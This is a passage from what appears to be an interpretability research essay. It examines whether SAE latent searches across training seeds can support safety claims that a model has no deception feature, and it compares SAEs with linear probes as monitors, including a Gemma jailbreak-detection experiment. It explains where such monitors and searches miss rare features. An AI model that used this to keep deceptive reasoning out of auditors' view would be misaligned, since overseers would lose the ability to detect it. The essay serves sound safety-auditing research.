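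The vector v can be added to the activations or removed from them, like a latent's decoder direction. A linear probe is a classifier that learns weights w and a threshold b so that w·x + b is positive when C is present. The most common form, logistic regression, is a convex problem, so its starting weights hardly affect the result. The difference of means requires no training. Both methods need labelled examples, which should not come from the texts on which the latent fires most strongly, because they would then have the same gaps as the latent.

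Two or three new seeds give only a rough estimate of how often a latent recurs. A latent that appears in half of all runs will appear in both of two new runs a quarter of the time. One that appears in 80% of runs will be missing from both only 4% of the time. The check is therefore better at identifying latents that almost never recur than at confirming that a latent almost always does.

The possible results support different claims:

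| Result | What the auditor can claim |
|---|---|
| The latent fails on the prompts kept for the final test. | Nothing about C, even if the latent recurs in every run |
| The latent passes, its matches fire on the same texts with the same effect, and the difference of means agrees. | The direction affects behaviour, and the latent is probably not an accident of the seed. |
| The latent passes and has no match, but the new searches find other latents that lead to the same conclusion. | The conclusion about the model, but not that this latent is the model's own unit |
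| The latent passes and the new searches find nothing, but the difference of means has the same effect. | The effect on behaviour, with a warning that the SAE search can miss it |
| The latent passes, but no other method or dictionary gives the same result. | Only that this direction has this effect on prompts like those tested |

A latent with a similar direction should not count as a match if it fires on different texts or has a different effect. Even the best result in the table does not prove that the latent is identical to the concept, because all of the SAEs could distort the concept in the same way.

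None of these results shows that watching the latent catches every instance of C, or that suppressing it removes C completely. To test watching, the auditor has to collect instances of C without using the latent, then count how many the latent catches. If it catches 70% and a linear probe catches 95% with no more false alarms, the probe is the better monitor, however often the latent recurs. To test suppression, the auditor can remove the latent's contribution and train a new probe on the edited activations. If the probe still detects C, information about C remains, and the model may be able to use it. The auditor should also keep trying to elicit the behaviour after the edit.

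### Whether the check costs too much

One objection to checking a latent across seeds is that retraining a large dictionary takes too much compute. Training two more SAEs triples the compute, and an outside auditor may not have the activations to train even one. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement between seeds fell as dictionaries got wider, so the dictionaries that take the most compute to retrain are also the ones that most need the check.

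An auditor who cares about one latent can look for its match with little extra computation, by comparing its direction with each of the 2.1 million in the new dictionary. Pairing every latent would take far longer. A dictionary of 2.1 million is 32 times as large as the largest one that Song and colleagues matched, so the Hungarian algorithm would take about 33,000 times as long, or more than a decade.

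Training smaller SAEs with new seeds would take less compute, but the results would be harder to interpret. Finding the same latent in a smaller dictionary would be stronger evidence than the full check would give, because the latent would have appeared despite a change in both width and seed. If the latent is missing, the smaller dictionary may just have had too few latents to include it.

Another reply is that audits don't need consistent latents, because auditors use the SAE only to find hypotheses. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues say that their SAE quickly gave them hypotheses to test and that they made faster progress with it than with simpler methods. Once researchers have used a latent to identify a possible villainous persona, they can test that idea with new prompts and a difference of means, and they no longer need the latent. This argument is convincing for positive findings.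 It also makes sense for an auditor to start by testing the latent on new prompts and comparing it with a difference of means, since both take very little compute compared with training an SAE.

If the audit claims only that a direction affects behaviour, the auditor needs no further tests. If a developer plans to use the latent as a monitor, the auditor should next test how many cases it catches. If the report calls the latent the model's own representation of C, the auditor needs to retrain the dictionary, or can leave that claim out if they can't afford to.

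## Safety arguments that rest on finding no latent

An auditor who finds a latent can test it by intervening on it, but if a search of the dictionary finds no latents about deception, there is nothing to intervene on. The conclusion that the model has no feature for deception then depends on how completely the dictionary covers the model's features.

### The hope of checking every feature

The plan to list a model's features and check them for danger dates from 2022, when Elhage and colleagues wrote the line, quoted by Paulo and Belrose, about enumerating all features. Under this plan, a safe model could still have features for deception, since any model that can follow a detective story has to represent lying somehow. A more realistic aim was to show that no such feature takes part in, say, answering a user's questions. But that is still a claim about every deception feature, so a gap in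 the list would undermine it just as badly.

*Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) explains how a complete list of a model's features could help support safety claims. Machine learning researchers normally measure average performance on familiar kinds of data, whereas "a model will never lie" is a claim about the worst case, including inputs nobody has tried. Researchers can't try every input, but they could go through a complete, finite set of features. Olah called this a "vague, highly speculative idea" that depends on solving superposition and scaling the methods to large models.

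Researchers have since come to disagree. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, still hoped that interpretability might let developers block all jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training) and characterise the dangerous knowledge a model has. Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied to that line of thinking in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He no longer believes that interpretability is the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. One of his reasons is that researchers who find no deception circuit may have missed it. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports that the most ambitious vision of the field is "probably dead". *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, December 2025) describes his team's move away from seeking complete understanding and towards work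 that it can test on today's models.

Sam Marks, one of the researchers behind the auditing game, calls the old plan "enumerative safety". He thinks people who were excited about SAEs because of it should now change their minds a good deal. He was not relying on it himself, since he expects that if interpretability will ever be useful, a vague and approximate version should be useful already.

### What the argument assumes

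In its simplest form, the argument is that the dictionary contains a latent for every feature of the model and none of these latents represents deception, so the model has no feature for deception.

The premise about the search is hard to check in a large dictionary. Auditors usually search labels written by a language model, and a label can leave out part of what a latent responds to. Better labels take a lot of compute. In *Safe-SAIL*, a framework for finding and interpreting safety-related latents, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe the cost of detailed explanations as prohibitively high.

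Seed variance undermines the premise that a dictionary lists all of a model's features. In each of the nine Pythia 160M runs, about 35% of the latents match nothing in the other eight, for a total of about 100,000 unmatched latents. Some of these are surely noise or new descriptions of material the other runs had already captured, but a researcher who stopped after eight runs would have had no grounds for calling the list of features complete.

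Even a complete list of a model's features might not be enough to show that the model is safe. In *The Strong Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith borrows a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A chess program might store a rule for how knights move and look it up, or it might have circuits and heuristics that produce legal knight moves, with no part that represents the rule. Similarly, a model could have habits that mislead users but no feature for misleading them, in which case no SAE would find a latent for it, whatever the seed.

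### How often several runs would all miss a feature

Suppose the model does have a feature for deception, and each training run has an independent probability p of producing a latent for it. The probability that n runs all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The average reappearance rate in Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries was about 75%. If a deception feature had that chance of appearing in each run, three runs would all miss it with probability 0.25³, or 1.6%. Finding no deception latent in three dictionaries would then be fairly good evidence that the feature doesn't exist.

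But few of those latents had a rate near the average. Suppose instead that three quarters of features appear in every run and the other quarter in only 5% of runs. The average rate is still about 76%, but extra runs help much less. The table gives the probability that every run misses a randomly chosen feature.

| Runs | All features have p = 0.75 | Three quarters have p = 1, one quarter p = 0.05 |
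|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 24% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 21% |
| 10 | 0.0001% | 15% |
| 50 | practically 0 | 1.9% |

In the right-hand column, one run is enough to find all the common features, and each later run has a 5% chance (p = 0.05) of finding any given rare one. An auditor would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of finding a particular rare feature, and 299 runs if p were 0.01.

Some features may have almost no chance of being found in any run of the same SAE design. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) reports that SAEs fail to recover concepts when the SAE design ignores certain properties of how the model arranges those concepts, and that a new design uncovered previously hidden concepts. Training the old design with more seeds would probably not have uncovered them.

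### Why the latents in one run are a biased sample

Even the right-hand column may be too optimistic, because reappearance rates are measured only on latents that at least one run has found, and features that appear often are more likely to be in that sample.

Take one run with 1,000 latents, of which 750 appear in every run and 250 appear in 5% of runs. If a feature appears in only one run in twenty, then for each such feature that this run caught, there should be about 19 that it missed. The total number of features is therefore about

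750 / 1 + 250 / 0.05 = 750 + 5,000 = 5,750

One run shows 1,000 of these features, or 17%. The latents in that run reappear at an average rate of 76%, but the average across all features is only 17%. Three runs together would show about 1,460 features, so a randomly chosen feature would have a 75% chance of being absent from all three, not 21%.

Suppose an auditor starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the model has the feature, then finds no latent for it in three dictionaries. If every feature has p = 0.75, the chance that the model has the feature falls to under 2%. In the example with 5,750 features, it falls only to 43%.

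These numbers are illustrative and assume that the model has a fixed list of features that one could count. Even if it does, the total depends mostly on the rates that are hardest to measure. If the 250 rare latents had p = 0.01 instead of 0.05, the total would be 25,750. A latent with no match in any of 95 other runs could have any rate up to about 3%.

If different seeds merely produce different bases for the same region of activation space, the count is meaningless. Gerasimov and colleagues think this often happens with unstable latents. Suppose every run describes a 20-dimensional region with 20 perpendicular latents, and the seed rotates them at random. Each run covers the whole region, so nothing is missing. Yet a latent has only about a 0.4% chance of a match in another run at a cosine threshold of 0.7, so the formula would give about 5,000 features. With a threshold of 0.5, the chance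 rises to about 20% and the total drops to about 100, even though the model and the dictionaries are the same.

This only partly helps the auditor. If the model's direction for deception lies in that region but none of the 20 latents points along it, an auditor who searches the labels will still find nothing, because the information in the dictionary is spread over latents that look unrelated to deception.

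### Rare features and the part that SAEs leave out

The features that matter for safety may be among the rarest. Weng and colleagues call safety a "low-frequency concept domain", and the rarest latents in Song and colleagues' dictionaries had the poorest matches in other runs.

It is hard to say how much of a large model a dictionary covers. The only estimate is second-hand. Smith's *The Strong Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong* reports Anthropic's speculation that there may be "orders of magnitude" more features than its SAE with 34 million latents had found. If that means a hundred times as many, the dictionary covered about 1%. Smith thinks a key reason for such estimates is that models can recall facts for which nobody has found a latent. He doubts that every fact needs its own feature, so the estimate may be much too high. Either way, an auditor who found no latent for one of those facts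 and concluded that the model didn't know it would have been wrong.

The dictionary also leaves out part of every activation, the reconstruction error x − x̂. Even the most accurate GPT-2 SAEs in Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison left about 10% of the variance unexplained. A feature that is active on one token in 100,000, and contributes as much as a typical activation when it is, accounts for roughly 0.001% of the variance, so the unexplained part has room for about 10,000 such features. The error has no labels to read, but an auditor with examples of deception could train a linear probe on the error alone. If the probe works, the dictionary has missed something relevant.

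A commenter on Nanda's essay suggests a way around the problem: if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out anything undetected in the rest. With current SAEs, this would make the model much less capable, judging by how much worse GPT-4 predicts text with its SAE inserted. Another participant doubts that it would be safe, because a reconstruction can carry unwanted information in the exact strengths of its latents, or in latents that don't quite mean what researchers think.

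### Harmful intent in Gemma

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran an experiment in 2025 that comes close to testing the argument from absence. They wanted to detect harmful user requests to Gemma 2 9B, including those disguised by jailbreaks. They compared linear probes on the model's activations with probes that used only SAE latents.

The training set had about 4,000 prompts. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, and other prompts paired harmful-looking text with an innocent instruction, such as asking how many words the text contained. The main test used 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks and innocent instructions that did not occur in training. The researchers expected latents to do well on this test because, if latents correspond to the model's own concepts, a probe that uses only a few of them should be less likely to rely on patterns peculiar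 to the training set.

The ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. The best single latent from Gemma Scope did worse. Probes that combined five or more latents nearly matched the linear probe on familiar prompts but transferred less well to the new ones, although the researchers had predicted they would transfer better.

Some of the gap came from the SAEs' training text. The Gemma Scope SAEs for the chat model were trained on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, not on the model's own conversations. After the researchers trained them further on such conversations, the best single latent improved a good deal and in some cases came close to the linear probe. Training more seeds on the original text would not have fixed this problem.

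Smith and colleagues offer two explanations for the remaining gap. The model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case the SAE is working as intended and the linear probe combines many concepts. Alternatively, the model may have such a concept and the SAE has learned it badly. Marks objects that the experiment is weak evidence about whether SAEs decompose activations correctly, because even a perfect SAE might not give probes that generalise better.

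This objection is reasonable, but the argument from absence still fails. A linear probe could easily read information about harmful intent from the activations. An auditor who had only the original dictionary and inferred from its lack of a good latent that the model doesn't represent harmful intent would have been wrong under either explanation. The probe can't show whether the model uses the information.

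Other comparisons found similar results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), SAE probes beat simpler methods on some datasets, but adding them to a collection of those methods did not consistently improve performance. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the same researchers, describes these results as substantially more negative than their earlier ones. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes".

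A linear probe needs labelled examples, however, so it can only look for something the auditor has already thought of. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that SAEs may be less effective for acting on known concepts but are especially good at finding unknown ones. Smith and colleagues had a small success of this kind when they learned from SAE latents that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, for instance in whether they ended in brackets. But a tool can be very good at such discoveries and still miss most of what is there, so its successes are little evidence that a concept is absent when a search finds no latent for it.

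### Whether a missing feature could be too weak to matter

A defender of the argument might reply that a feature too weak to recur across seeds is probably too weak to be dangerous. The masking experiments on GPT-2 partly support this, since removing unstable latents had little effect on the model's predictions.

But those experiments measured average loss, which rare behaviour barely affects. Suppose a deployed model processes a billion tokens a day and a feature is active on one token in a million, or 1,000 times a day. If one in a hundred of those activations leads to a harmful action, the model takes ten harmful actions a day because of this feature. Yet the feature barely affects the SAE's training loss. An SAE trains to reduce average error, so nothing in its training would favour a latent for this feature over one for a common word ending.

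A better version of the reply is that sustained deception would probably use many features, and a dictionary would have to miss all of them. To deceive a user over a long conversation, a model would probably need to keep track of what the user believes, what is true and whether anyone is checking. If ten features were involved and each had a 17% chance of appearing in a given run, one run would miss all ten only about 16% of the time. This is somewhat reassuring, but the calculation treats the ten as independent, and they might all be missing for the same reason, such as a lack of suitable conversations in the training text. The latents that did appear might also look harmless, since any model that can teach or tell a story would be expected to have a latent for what another person believes.

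### What several dictionaries could support

Training several dictionaries can rule out features that the method usually finds. If a feature appears in at least half of all runs, all five runs in a set of five will miss it at most about 3% of the time. Ruling out features that appear in at least a tenth of runs takes 29 runs for 95% confidence. An auditor who finds no deception latent in five dictionaries could therefore claim that the model probably has no deception feature that this SAE design, trained on this text, would find in at least half of runs. This claim assumes that the auditor's search would have recognised the latent.

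The auditor can make a failed search more informative by measuring how often the search succeeds on comparison concepts. These should be concepts that the model demonstrably knows and that are about as rare in the training text as the concept of interest. The auditor would search for them in the same dictionaries by the same method. If the search finds 45 out of 50, its miss rate is about 10%, and finding nothing on deception would lower a 50% suspicion to about 9%. If it finds only 10 out of 50, the suspicion would fall only to 44%. Even if it found all 50, the true miss rate could still be as high as 6%. This check needs no assumption about how many features the model has, and it accounts for bad labels as well as missing latents. Its weak point is the choice of comparison concepts, because deception may be harder to find than equally rare concepts.

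The auditor could have colleagues train several hidden behaviours into copies of the model, one per copy, and count how many the search uncovers. A list of rare chemicals, for example, would be a poor comparison because a few distinctive words identify each one. Training in hidden behaviours takes more work than training extra seeds, but it tests the search on the kind of thing the auditor is afraid of missing.
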